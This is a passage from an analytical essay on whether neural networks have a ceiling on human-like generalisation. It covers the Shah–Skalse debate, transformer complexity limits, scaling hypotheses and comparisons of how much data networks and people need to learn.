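Shah separately addressed a fifth argument, which is that predicting text and doing science are different tasks, so there is no reason to expect a system that is good at one to be good at the other. Shah first answered that some of the text contains human reasoning, and that the simplest program for predicting it would plausibly have to reason too. Skalse doubted that networks find the simplest program and suggested that they might instead rely on a huge collection of shallow rules. Shah later drew a human parallel here too, noting that brains learn to repeat whatever led to food or sex, which is also a different task from doing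 science. Skalse replied that animals learn this way and do no science, but called the fifth argument one of the weaker ones.

These replies follow a general rule. Shah does not let an argument about networks change his mind about them if it would also lead to a false conclusion about people. Skalse found the rule sensible but denied that it applied here, arguing that the brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent, so an argument about what gradient descent produces is not an argument about brains.

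Bayes' rule helps to show what each of them has established. Call a learner limited if it can never generalise as well as people, and let $F$ be the property that an argument cites, such as having finitely many parts that vary in strength. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{limited}\mid F)}{P(\text{not limited}\mid F)} = \frac{P(F\mid \text{limited})}{P(F\mid \text{not limited})}\times\frac{P(\text{limited})}{P(\text{not limited})}$$

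The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common $F$ is among limited and unlimited learners. The brain is an unlimited learner and has $F$, so $F$ is probably not rare among unlimited learners. Suppose 80 per cent of them have it. Since no probability can exceed 1, the ratio is then at most $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and someone who gave a limit a 25 per cent chance should raise that to no more than about 29 per cent. If every unlimited learner has $F$, the argument gives no reason to raise the figure. Shah's rule is therefore very nearly right, although we cannot tell exactly how common $F$ is from a single example, the brain.

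The property could also be learning by gradient descent from a nearly blank start. The brain probably does not learn this way, so its success is not evidence that such learners can do as well as people. If half of all limited learners had this property and only 5 per cent of unlimited ones did, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and the probability that networks are limited would rise from 25 to 77 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody can get real ones by counting learners, because the dispute is about which group networks belong to. The difference between brains and networks does not by itself supply a ratio, so Skalse needs a reason to think that it limits what networks can do.

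Skalse offers the start of one. He suspects that gradient descent tends to produce representations that place similar things close together, and seldom produces the sentence-like kind that would let a network handle new combinations. Researchers can test this. If he is right, it would partly meet the second and third conditions. It would not meet the fourth, because he grants that networks could in principle contain sentence-like representations and only doubts that they would learn them. Shah gives a "decently high" probability to some real difference that neither of them had thought of. Shah's rule removes some bad arguments for a ceiling, but it does not make such a difference less likely.

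### Who has to prove what

Ngo puts the burden of proof on people who expect networks to do much worse than brains. Skalse instead argues that brains and networks differ so much in structure and behaviour that we should assume by default that deep learning misses important principles of human thought. Both could be right, because a network might miss those principles and still generalise as well by other means. Shah and colleagues note that many systems that outperform people, at board games or at predicting the shapes of proteins, seem to work quite differently from people.

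The burden of proof depends on the claim. Anyone who says that networks will never generalise as well as people owes an account of what stops them, and it has to meet the four conditions. The lack of a good argument for a ceiling is not enough to show that networks will match people, so anyone who predicts this owes evidence too. How little data people need is awkward for that prediction, just as the success of networks is awkward for the claim that there is a ceiling. Someone who answers every shortfall by saying that a bigger model or a new method will fix it, without saying when or how we could tell, is protecting a theory from refutation in much the way that Popper criticised. Ngo's claim that the possibility deserves significant credence needs less support than either prediction.

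Safety planners can reasonably act on even less evidence. Shah and colleagues say that if progress stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the dangers it addresses. If they assumed a ceiling and were wrong, they would be unprepared for systems more capable than any person. That is a good reason to prepare for such systems, though it does not make them any more likely.

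## Whether a learner that generalises can still have a ceiling

A network can handle many new cases perfectly and still be unable to handle others, for a reason that anyone can check on paper. The argument against a ceiling starts from the fact that networks already do well on some cases outside their training, but that fact is compatible with a ceiling.

### A network that cannot copy odd numbers

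People readily apply a universal rule to items they have never seen, but Marcus (1998) argued in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* that the networks popular at the time could not. In one of his tasks, the learner had to copy five-digit binary numbers. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and all the test cases were odd numbers, which end in 1. Marcus reported that people usually copy the odd numbers easily.

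A plain network for this task connects each of five inputs to each of five outputs, so it has 25 connections. In a simplified version, output $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is digit $j$ of the input and $w_{ij}$ is the parameter, or weight, on the connection from input $j$ to output $i$. An output above 0.5 counts as a 1, and anything lower as a 0. The correct value of output $i$ is $x_i$, so if training reduces the squared error, gradient descent changes each weight by

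$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,(\hat{y}_i - x_i)\,x_j$$

Each change is proportional to the error at the output and to the digit at the input.

This network generalises well to even numbers. Suppose the training examples are just 10000, 01000, 00100 and 00010. Each contains a single 1, so training on it changes only the weights from that input, until the weight to the matching output is 1 and the other four are 0. The network then copies the other twelve even numbers correctly.

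The last input is 0 for every even number. That makes $\Delta w_{i5}$ zero at every step, however large the error, so the five weights from the last input keep their random starting values. Training has also set the other weights into the last output to 0. For an odd number, the last output is therefore $w_{55}$. If that weight started at 0.2, the network gives a final 0 for every odd number.

More training does not help, because there are only sixteen even five-digit binary numbers and all of them end in 0. Extra layers do not help either, because any change to the weights leaving the last input is still multiplied by that 0. A penalty on large weights would shrink the unused ones towards zero, and the network would then ignore the last digit. Adding odd numbers to the training examples would mean that they were no longer an unfamiliar kind of case. The network therefore has a ceiling in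 principle, although it generalises well elsewhere.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained such a network on all sixteen even numbers 100 times, with different random starting weights each time. It copied every even number and, on average, 12 per cent of the odd ones. The occasional successes on odd numbers presumably came from lucky starting weights.

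### What removes this ceiling

Mitchell and Bowers also trained a network that applies one set of weights at every position. Image-recognition networks do this so that what they learn about a dog in one corner of a picture also works in the other corners. Let $v$ be the shared weight from each digit to the output in the same position. Its change adds up the contributions of all five positions:

$$\Delta v = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{5} (\hat{y}_i - x_i)\,x_i$$

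The fifth term is still always zero, but the other four are enough for the network to learn to copy, and it uses the same weight for the last digit. This network copied every odd number correctly.

The plain network can compute anything the shared-weight network can. Someone could have made the plain network copy odd numbers by setting a few of its weights by hand, but training had no way of finding those values. The ceiling came from one design combined with one way of training it, and engineers removed it by making the network less flexible.

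One might object that Mitchell and Bowers knew what the test would be and built the answer into the network. They did something similar in a second experiment, based on a study in which seven-month-old infants learned patterns such as "ga ti ga" and recognised them in new syllables. A plain network scored 45 per cent on new syllables, about the same as guessing, while a network that shared weights across syllables scored 100 per cent. In both experiments, people worked out which differences should not matter and designed the network to ignore them, so the results don't show that a network would acquire such a bias by itself.

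But people also bring a bias to the copying task. Mitchell and Bowers point out that the task is easy for us because we see at once that the digits and positions match. If arbitrary symbols replaced the digits, so that "!h\*7@" had to become "8j?:y", people would find it much harder to guess what to do with an unfamiliar symbol.

Marcus limited his criticism to a popular class of networks and suggested that a design that manipulates symbols might avoid the problem. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, later proved part of his criticism and refuted its extension to transformers. For example, a network might be trained to say whether two symbols are the same using pairs made from A and B, then tested on pairs made from C and D. A plain network has a separate input for each symbol in each place. Training never activates the inputs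 for C and D, so swapping their second-place inputs would make no difference to training. But the swap turns the pair CC into CD. Over many random starts, the network must therefore give the same spread of answers to both pairs, however many examples with A and B it trains on, even though only CC matches.

A transformer can compare the symbols in its input directly with one another. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a very wide one-layer transformer, with only its last layer trained, generalises to unseen symbols on a large family of such tasks. With high probability its error is at most

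$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, $C$ is a constant that depends on the task, and $\rho$ is large when no single symbol turns up in a big share of the examples. A million examples built from the same few symbols would make the first term tiny and leave the second as it was. The guarantee needs variety as well as quantity.

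Transformers also hit a ceiling on a related task, in which the answer was itself a symbol that had never appeared in training. Large transformers could not even copy the symbol, and they did worse as they grew. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fixed this by adding a single parameter to each attention head, the part of a transformer that relates items to one another. Someone who had tried only larger models would have wrongly concluded that transformers cannot learn to copy such symbols.

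### Why "can approximate any function" settles little

The universal approximation theorem shows that a network with enough units can come as close as one likes to any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. This is relevant to any claim that no network could even represent what a brain does, because it shows that suitable parameters exist. It doesn't prove that networks have no ceiling, although it is sometimes cited as doing so. Gradient descent may not find those parameters, as happened with the plain copying network, and the theorem doesn't show how many examples it would need to find them.

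Skalse offered a simpler case, a table that stores all its training text and predicts whichever word most often followed the same passage. Given enough text from a fixed source, the table would also eventually reach any level of accuracy. Nobody expects to build general intelligence this way, because it could require more text than anyone could ever write.

His more interesting example was a random forest. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input to reach an answer. A random forest combines the answers of many trees, each trained on a somewhat different sample of the data. Skalse thought an enormous forest trained on the same text as GPT-3 would probably write impressively, though less well than GPT-3. It could approximate any function, and it would keep improving with more data. Yet he doubted many people would expect general intelligence from it.

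Shah found it "pretty plausible", for the same reasons as with networks. He thought it less likely than with networks only because he had not seen forests keep improving as far, and because forests seemed a little less like brains. Skalse did not rule it out, but thought a forest was unlikely to learn representations that would carry over to very different cases.

Forests have a provable ceiling on some tasks. A standard forest predicts a number by averaging answers from its training examples. If it learns to double the numbers from 1 to 100, it can never give an answer above 200, so however many trees it has, it can't give the correct answer of 300 for 150. A learner can therefore generalise and improve with data and still have a ceiling. This does not settle the argument about text, because a forest that predicts one symbol at a time could in principle write out 300 digit by digit. Neither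 Skalse nor Shah pointed to an experiment on that, and Shah's position is at least consistent. Skalse has an intuition that forests would stay shallow, and doubts whether networks are so different.

The no-free-lunch theorem can seem to imply that no learner generalises at all. Suppose each of the 32 five-digit binary numbers is labelled "yes" or "no", and a learner knows the labels of the sixteen even ones. There are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, ways to label the odd ones, and any given odd number is labelled "yes" in exactly half of them. So any learner's guesses about the odd numbers will be right half the time, on average across all the possible labellings.

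The theorem shows that every learner needs an inductive bias. This applies to brains as much as to networks, so the theorem doesn't imply that networks generalise worse than people. It also cannot show whose bias suits the world better.

### Limits on how many steps a transformer can take

The best-developed theory of what networks cannot do concerns transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through each of them once before the transformer produces the next piece of text. A longer question gives each layer more to process but does not add layers. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that has to answer straight away can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided the precision of its internal numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. TC⁰ contains the problems a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, with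 a reasonable number of simple components at each stage.

TC⁰ probably excludes keeping track of five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps, and working out whether a long formula made of "and", "or" and "not" is true. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has proved TC⁰ to be smaller than the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). If the two were equal, the TC⁰ limit would exclude very little. Whether or not they are equal, a transformer that answers straight away and whose internal numbers have a fixed precision provably cannot tell, for inputs of every length, whether more than half of the digits are 1s.

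Transformers can get round the limit on steps by writing. If the model writes down where the cups are after each swap, every new line needs only one easy step from the line before. The gain depends on how much the model may write:

| Written steps allowed | What the transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A number that grows like the logarithm of the input's length | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
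| A number that grows like a fixed power of the input's length | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer program can solve |

The result in the third row is also from Merrill and Sabharwal, and it holds for a slightly idealised kind of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report a 2026 proof of the result in the last row for the kind of attention that real models use.

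These results show what a transformer could do with some setting of its parameters but, like universal approximation, not whether training would find that setting. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied what a transformer can learn from short worked examples and then apply to longer ones. Under an idealised model of training, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions, they found that this was again limited to problems in TC⁰. So a transformer that writes out its steps could in principle follow any number of swaps, but training on short lists would not reliably teach it to follow long ones.

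They traced the difficulty to two operations that don't carry over to longer texts, copying arbitrary strings and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times. To address this, they give each position its own label and have the model write down changes ("from 1 to 0") instead of current values. If the number of labels grows with the problem, a transformer can in theory learn to run any program at any length.

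In the experiments, small transformers trained on sequences of up to 30 items failed on longer ones when they used ordinary written steps. Recording changes alone let them tell whether a sequence twice as long contained an even number of 1s. Labels let them follow the order of five objects at about 1.7 times the training length, and they did better still when they also recorded changes. Labels also helped three existing language models that had no special training for these tasks. The proof assumes an endless supply of labels, but a large finite supply would be enough for a real model because it can read only a limited amount of text at once.

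Such limits can be partly predicted. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) considers patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, and gives a procedure for deciding which of them transformers will extend to longer inputs. In tests, accuracy held up on the patterns the procedure picked out and collapsed on the rest. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general method can compute how long the training examples must be before a transformer gets all longer cases right. Researchers can therefore sometimes know that a transformer will eventually learn a pattern without being able to work out how long its training examples must be.

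There is no comparable theory for networks in general, and one would be extremely hard to get. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains why in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Proving that P ≠ NP (that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly) would require showing, among other things, that every possible set of network weights fails on those problems. Fortnow adds that researchers have no real idea why neural networks are as powerful as they are. The lack of a proved ceiling for all networks is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

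Limits that rest on unproved assumptions also deserve some caution. Many results about hard problems relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that, roughly, the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. A new algorithm refuted it in October 2026. The separate assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time may well be true, but it is also unproved.

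### Whether a brain answering at a glance has the same limit

A person who has to answer at a glance also has time for only a few steps of processing in the brain. If a brain cell takes about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, an answer within a fifth of a second can depend on a chain of at most about forty cells. Someone shown a list of fifty swaps would struggle to say at a glance where each cup ends up. They would have to work through the list, and if it was long they would probably want to write down the positions as they went.

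The theorems do not apply exactly to brains, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas a brain has a fixed number of cells and can take in only so much at a glance. Brain cells may also do more than the simple components of a TC⁰ circuit. But the limit arises because the problem needs more stages as it grows and the number of stages is fixed, and that reason applies to anything that must answer quickly. By Shah's rule, the limit is therefore no reason to expect networks to do worse than people. The brain can take extra steps silently, while a standard transformer has to write them down, which may make it slower or clumsier but does not stop it from taking them.

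### Falling error and growing ability

People who expect networks to keep improving often point to how regularly their error falls as developers add computing power. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that error on held-out test data falls along a predictable curve as computing power grows. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. Enthusiasts tend to state the strong version as a claim about general ability.

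The copying network shows how the weak claim can hold without the strong one. Its error on held-out even numbers falls to zero while it still fails on odd ones. Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a falling error on them doesn't measure performance on out-of-distribution cases. Language models are a less artificial example. Skalse noted that even GPT-1, from 2018, predicted the next word more accurately than people do, yet it was far worse than people at answering questions.

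Shah argues that predicting text very well requires modelling whatever produced it, and an argument like this is supposed to connect the two claims. Sutskever made much the same point in 2023. The argument may be right when prediction error is very low, but it doesn't establish how low the error has to be.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the weak hypothesis is testable but not very interesting, and that the strong one is interesting but cannot be tested, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. They add that some apparently sudden new abilities vanish when researchers use a smoother measure of success. Calling the strong hypothesis untestable seems a little too harsh, because anyone who names an ability, a test and an amount of computing power in advance has made a testable prediction. But supporters have seldom done so, and developers have changed their training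 methods as well as the size of their models, which makes it hard to credit later successes to scale alone.

Vague predictions of failure have fared no better. In 2022 Fortnow observed that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, such as adding up many numbers, and thought that a system able to fill in the details of his own proofs was a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he had not imagined that models would find the proofs themselves in under five years. The failures he described were real, but he gave no reason why they should last. The copying example comes with such a reason, so we can say exactly which changes will remove the failure and which will not.

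A network that generalises may still have a limit on how far it can do so, so evidence that networks generalise is not enough to show that they have no ceiling. The known ceilings have identifiable causes, such as weights that never change, new symbols that a network cannot tell apart, or too few steps for the problem. Engineers could remove each of these and still have a neural network. This is encouraging for the view that networks have no ceiling, but the known cases are a biased sample, because a ceiling is much easier to remove once someone understands it, and there may be others that nobody understands yet. A ceiling for all networks would need a cause that no change of design, training or format could remove.

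## How much of the gap in data survives a fair comparison

Much of the support for the view that human generalisation depends on special features of the brain comes from one ratio, the data a network needs divided by the data a person needs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, Patel puts this ratio at close to a million. It varies enormously depending on what one counts as data and which ability one measures, and for at least one ability the gap disappears.

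### Patel's ratio

Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that makes 11.7 million words a year and about 210 million by age eighteen, which Patel rounds to 200 million. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Dividing by 200 million gives a ratio of 50,000 for a model that trains on 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 for 100 trillion and 2.5 million for 500 trillion. A ratio "close to a million" is therefore possible, but towards the upper end of this range.

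Companies mostly keep secret how much text they train their best models on, so the upper end is partly guesswork. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, which Meta released openly, and about 100 million words for a thirteen-year-old. That is a ratio of 150,000, although the paper describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000). *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children receive 10 to 100 million words in early development and that modern models often train on 1 to 10 trillion, so the ratio could be anywhere from 10,000 to a million. Tokens are a little shorter than words, but correcting for that makes little difference to ranges this wide.

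A ratio of totals also does not measure sample efficiency, because the model and the eighteen-year-old end up with different abilities. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about contract law and protein chemistry, and some of its extra text went into learning that range. The model is worse than the teenager at other things despite all the text, and for those the ratio understates the gap. A fair comparison has to measure how much data each learner needed to acquire the same ability.

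### Data from the senses

A word count leaves out everything else that children see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that sensory information would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The ratio could then be anywhere from 20 (10 trillion divided by 500 billion) to 50,000 (500 trillion divided by 10 billion).

Counting the data in bits favours the networks even more. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before the age of twelve, so one eye delivers about $2 \times 10^{15}$ bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits each, takes up $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or about a third of what the child receives through that eye.

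Patel and Byrnes both reply that blind people are as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data that reaches the brain. If the quantity of sensory data explained why people need so little language, people blind from birth should need far more of it or understand far less, and neither seems to happen. Patel cites no study here, but the broad claim is hardly controversial.

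The reply is a valid objection to the bit count, but it does not show that people could learn as they do from language alone. Blind children still hear, handle objects, move about and get answers to their questions, so the remaining 1 per cent of the bits may include most of what matters. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and are still fully intelligent. This argument seems weaker, because sign languages are full languages and a child of signing parents may take in about as much language as a hearing child.

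### What people know before they start

Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how far people depend on prior knowledge when they learn a new video game. With familiar cues, such as ladders that look like ladders, people finished the game in under 2 minutes. When the researchers removed those cues without changing the underlying game, people took over 20 minutes, more than ten times as long. A network with random starting parameters lacks this prior knowledge in both versions, so comparing it with an adult on the ordinary game combines differences in learning ability with differences in prior knowledge.

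The usual example is driving, which Patel says a teenager can learn in about 20 hours (Sutskever's figure was ten). But by sixteen the teenager has been awake for about 93,000 hours, and has spent many of them watching things move and guessing what other people will do next. Counting 93,000 hours instead of 20 shrinks the ratio of a neural network's data to the teenager's by a factor of more than 4,600.

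Patel says that even with those sixteen years included, the teenager has had at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. By mid-2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla, or about 70 and 3,600 times the teenager's whole waking life. Patel's range fits Tesla's total but looks too high for Waymo's miles on real roads. Both estimates are crude, because companies don't necessarily train on every mile their cars drive, and they also train on simulated driving, of which Waymo has billions of miles. Some of the remaining gap may also arise because a network has to be small to run on a car's own computer.

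Prior knowledge explains why the 20 hours are enough, but people presumably got most of that knowledge from their own experience. The genome is far too small to store anything like a trained network's parameters, although evolution may have supplied useful biases.

### Learning a skill after the main training

Language models also have prior knowledge, which they gain in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Afterwards, they can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use a new programming tool after reading its manual once. Researchers call this in-context learning because it happens without any change to the model's parameters. On tasks like these, a model needs roughly as many new examples as a person does.

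Patel answers that models still need huge amounts of data for each professional skill developers add. Firms such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers to write realistic merger documents and specialists to convert old files into polished Word documents. According to Patel, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

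This is a better argument than the million-fold ratio because both learners now start with a broad education, but the evidence for it is thin. Patel relies mainly on job listings and the industry's revenue of billions of dollars a year. These show that developers find expert data worth buying, but they don't rule out a model reaching a junior lawyer's level with a hundredth as much. A developer selling one model to millions of people wants it to be reliable on every kind of contract, while a junior lawyer only has to handle the ones that arrive. It is also debatable whether a model's own attempts at a task count as data, since they use computing power but the only new information they bring in from outside is whether each attempt worked.

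To settle this, someone would have to teach people and pretrained models the same new skill from the same material, then test both on new cases. Researchers have done that for a skill much simpler than law.

### People and networks with the same 36 pictures

Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, taught people and networks to sort pictures of unfamiliar, computer-generated objects into three categories. Both trained on the same 36 pictures six times, and after each round they sorted 51 new pictures without feedback. The networks had already trained on the ImageNet photographs, as a rough substitute for an adult's visual experience.

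In the last round, people sorted 75 per cent of the new pictures correctly. Three older networks averaged 76 per cent in their best rounds, and three newer ones averaged 83 per cent. When the networks had a comparable start and identical data, they needed no more examples than people did.

But the two groups learned differently. Huber and colleagues measured the generalisation lag, the average difference between accuracy on the training pictures and accuracy on new ones. It was 0.2 percentage points for people and between 6 and 23 points for the networks. From early on, people did about as well on new pictures as on the training pictures. The networks learned the training pictures first, and their accuracy on new ones trailed behind.

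A small lag does not necessarily show that people generalise better, because a learner with a poor memory for the training pictures will also have one. By the end, people were right about only 79 per cent of the pictures they had practised six times, while the networks averaged 93 to 96 per cent. The newer networks also did better on new pictures, even though they had memorised more. The lag is evidence about how people learn, but in this experiment it did not make the networks need more data.

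Huber and colleagues tested only twelve people and analysed seven, leaving out one who started above chance and four who showed no clear improvement. These exclusions make people look better at the task than they were, and scoring each network at its best round does the same for the networks. People also had only 0.3 seconds to look at each picture, which may have lowered their scores.

### Language models that read only as much as a child hears

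The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. One main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates 10 million words with a child's exposure to language in the first two to five years of life, and 100 million with exposure up to about age twelve. The 2026 rules, set out in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), allow a model to go through its text the equivalent of ten times.

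*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 round did about as well on a grammar test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a nearly identical pair. The Llama model belongs to a family trained on trillions of tokens, so nearly all of its text was unnecessary for this ability. Children probably need even less text than the BabyLM models. They know most of their language's grammar by about age five, after perhaps 10 million words. That is a tenth of the text in the larger track, or a hundredth of the words if every repetition is counted.

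The same models did badly on other tests. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, they scored only a few points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also did worse than people and the Llama model on a set of reading tasks. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study that tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

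Some of the tests require extra training on each task. The organisers looked into putting the questions in a prompt instead, but concluded that robust in-context learning does not develop from so little text. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 25 to 50 times the 100 million words a twelve-year-old has met. Using a twelve-year-old is generous to the models, because children can reason flexibly about new tasks from early on and can master new games and devices by middle childhood (Frank, 2023).

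A better method might need less text than these models did. In the 2025 round, the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training task, while the most popular idea, presenting the text in a helpful order, was less successful. But no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' best baseline, which used the design that had won the year before. The competition also attracts mainly academic teams with modest computing power, so its results do not show what a leading company could do with 100 million words.

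*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 round. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar score posted in any of these languages at the time was 80.75 per cent, in English. The paper's own model, which learned only French, scored 85.97 per cent on a similar test in Quebec French. The tests are different, so the scores don't show that French is easier to learn, but they suggest that models can learn a good deal of grammar from little text in more than one language.

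Only about 29 million of BabyLM's 100 million words are speech to children. The rest includes film subtitles, children's books and simplified Wikipedia articles. Feng and colleagues instead used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children wore head cameras at home. One of their networks averaged 55 per cent on a grammar test when trained on one family's transcripts at a time, and scored 67 per cent when trained on all 2.8 million tokens together. It stayed at 50 per cent on world knowledge, no better than guessing.

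This is weaker evidence against networks than it looks, because a child who had heard 2.8 million words would not do well on the test either. If children hear 10 million words in their first two to five years, 2.8 million is between seven and seventeen months' worth.

### Video from children's head cameras

A transcript leaves out what the speakers were looking at, which a child might use to work out what words mean. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on both the video and the speech from 863 hours of children's head-camera recordings, then tested whether the networks could match words and sentences to pictures. Two quite different designs scored close to chance. When the same designs were trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs, they scored close to a standard model trained on captioned images from across the web.

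A caption describes its photograph, but a parent is often talking about something out of view. Lin and colleagues measured how much better words fit their own images than images picked at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. The captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the head-camera recordings 0.012. So besides more data than a child gets, these networks needed data in which people had already paired words with things. This is a problem for the view that sensory experience explains the gap, since networks that received some of the same experience could hardly use it.

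This still does not show that children beat networks given equal data. At ten waking hours a day, 863 hours is about three months of life, and no child understands many words at that age. A two-year-old has been awake for about ten times as long.

A different design made much better use of such recordings for learning to see, as opposed to learning to name things. The network in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) receives one full video frame and a tenth of the patches from a frame taken a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the few visible patches of the later one mainly add information about how things have moved. Once the network is trained, the researchers can get other information from it by changing its input slightly. To find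 the edges of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup and check which other parts of the picture the network predicts will move with it.

Aw and colleagues trained this network on 868 hours of children's recordings. It judged which of two points was further away with over 90 per cent accuracy. It was competitive with specialised systems at tracking movement in real videos, and it picked out objects about as well as some networks trained on human-labelled images. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, about two weeks of waking life, did similarly well on most tasks. The results were much worse when the researchers used the same recordings but hid equal parts of both frames during training.

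Aw and colleagues compared their network only with other AI systems, so we cannot say whether an infant needs more or less experience than it does. The network also does not learn the names of things. But earlier networks had done poorly with children's recordings, and a new training task was enough to change that. For this part of vision, much of the inefficiency came from particular training methods rather than from neural networks as such.

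### Does most of the gap dissolve?

In June 2026 one critic of Patel-style comparisons combined several of these corrections and argued that most of the gap disappears. The striking ratios compare educated people with networks that start from nothing, children who can see with text-only models, or a human brain with the much smaller network in a car. The critic added that developers have had little reason to save data because fresh text was cheap. Training on the same text four times reduces error almost as much as training once on four times as much fresh text, but using new text has usually made more commercial sense. The critic expected that known methods, including agents that practise inside a world model, could close most of the remaining gap, though usually by using more computing power.

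Byrnes objects that the driving example still shows a gap even if both learners get the same experience. He says that if any general learning algorithm that exists today spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then got 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction, it would not drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

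The critic agreed that some ideas were still missing but did not think this route would be easier, partly because the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer. The critic also gave a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years without a break is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times Byrnes's 30 hours but a sixth of the 105,000 hours that an eighteen-year-old has been awake. So even if the guess is right, either side could cite it, because the agent would need more data than a person only if the 18 years are left out.

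Byrnes's comparison is the right one because it gives both learners the same history. But nobody has run the experiment, so it is less decisive than it sounds. The argument that somebody would have done it by now also assumes that developers could cheaply provide 18 years of experience as rich as a child's, and they can't. Byrnes is probably right that better algorithms remain to be found. Aw and colleagues found one for a small part of vision, but their model is a neural network that learns by gradient descent, so the algorithms still undiscovered may also be ones that neural networks can use.

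Part of the disagreement is about what "most" means. If the corrections reduced the ratio from 500,000 to 500, they would remove 99.9 per cent of it, but a network would still need 500 times as much data as a person.

### How large the remaining gap is

The answer depends so much on the ability that a single figure would be misleading. These are rough estimates from the comparisons above.

| Ability | Data a network needs, relative to a person | Main weakness of the estimate |
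|---|---|---|
| Sorting new kinds of object, after earlier visual experience | About the same | Seven people and one set of objects, from Huber and colleagues |
| Grammar | About 10 times as much text, or 100 times counting repetition | Depends on when a child counts as having learned grammar |
| In-context learning | At least 25 to 50 times | Rests on when one mechanism formed in networks trained by ordinary methods |
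| Driving, counting a teenager's whole waking life | About 70 to 3,600 times | Miles driven are a poor measure of training data |
| Understanding text as broadly as an adult | Somewhere between 50 and 50,000 times | Nobody has found the point at which models match an adult |

The last row is the most important and the least certain. Its lower end comes from in-context learning, because a model without it can hardly be said to understand text as an adult does. Its upper end comes from Patel's figures. Models trained on 10 trillion tokens know more than any single adult about most subjects, so matching one adult probably took fewer. The top of the range is a thousand times the bottom. Patel's range, thousands to millions, overlaps with it but goes much higher, mainly because it counts all the training data and not just the amount needed to reach a human level.

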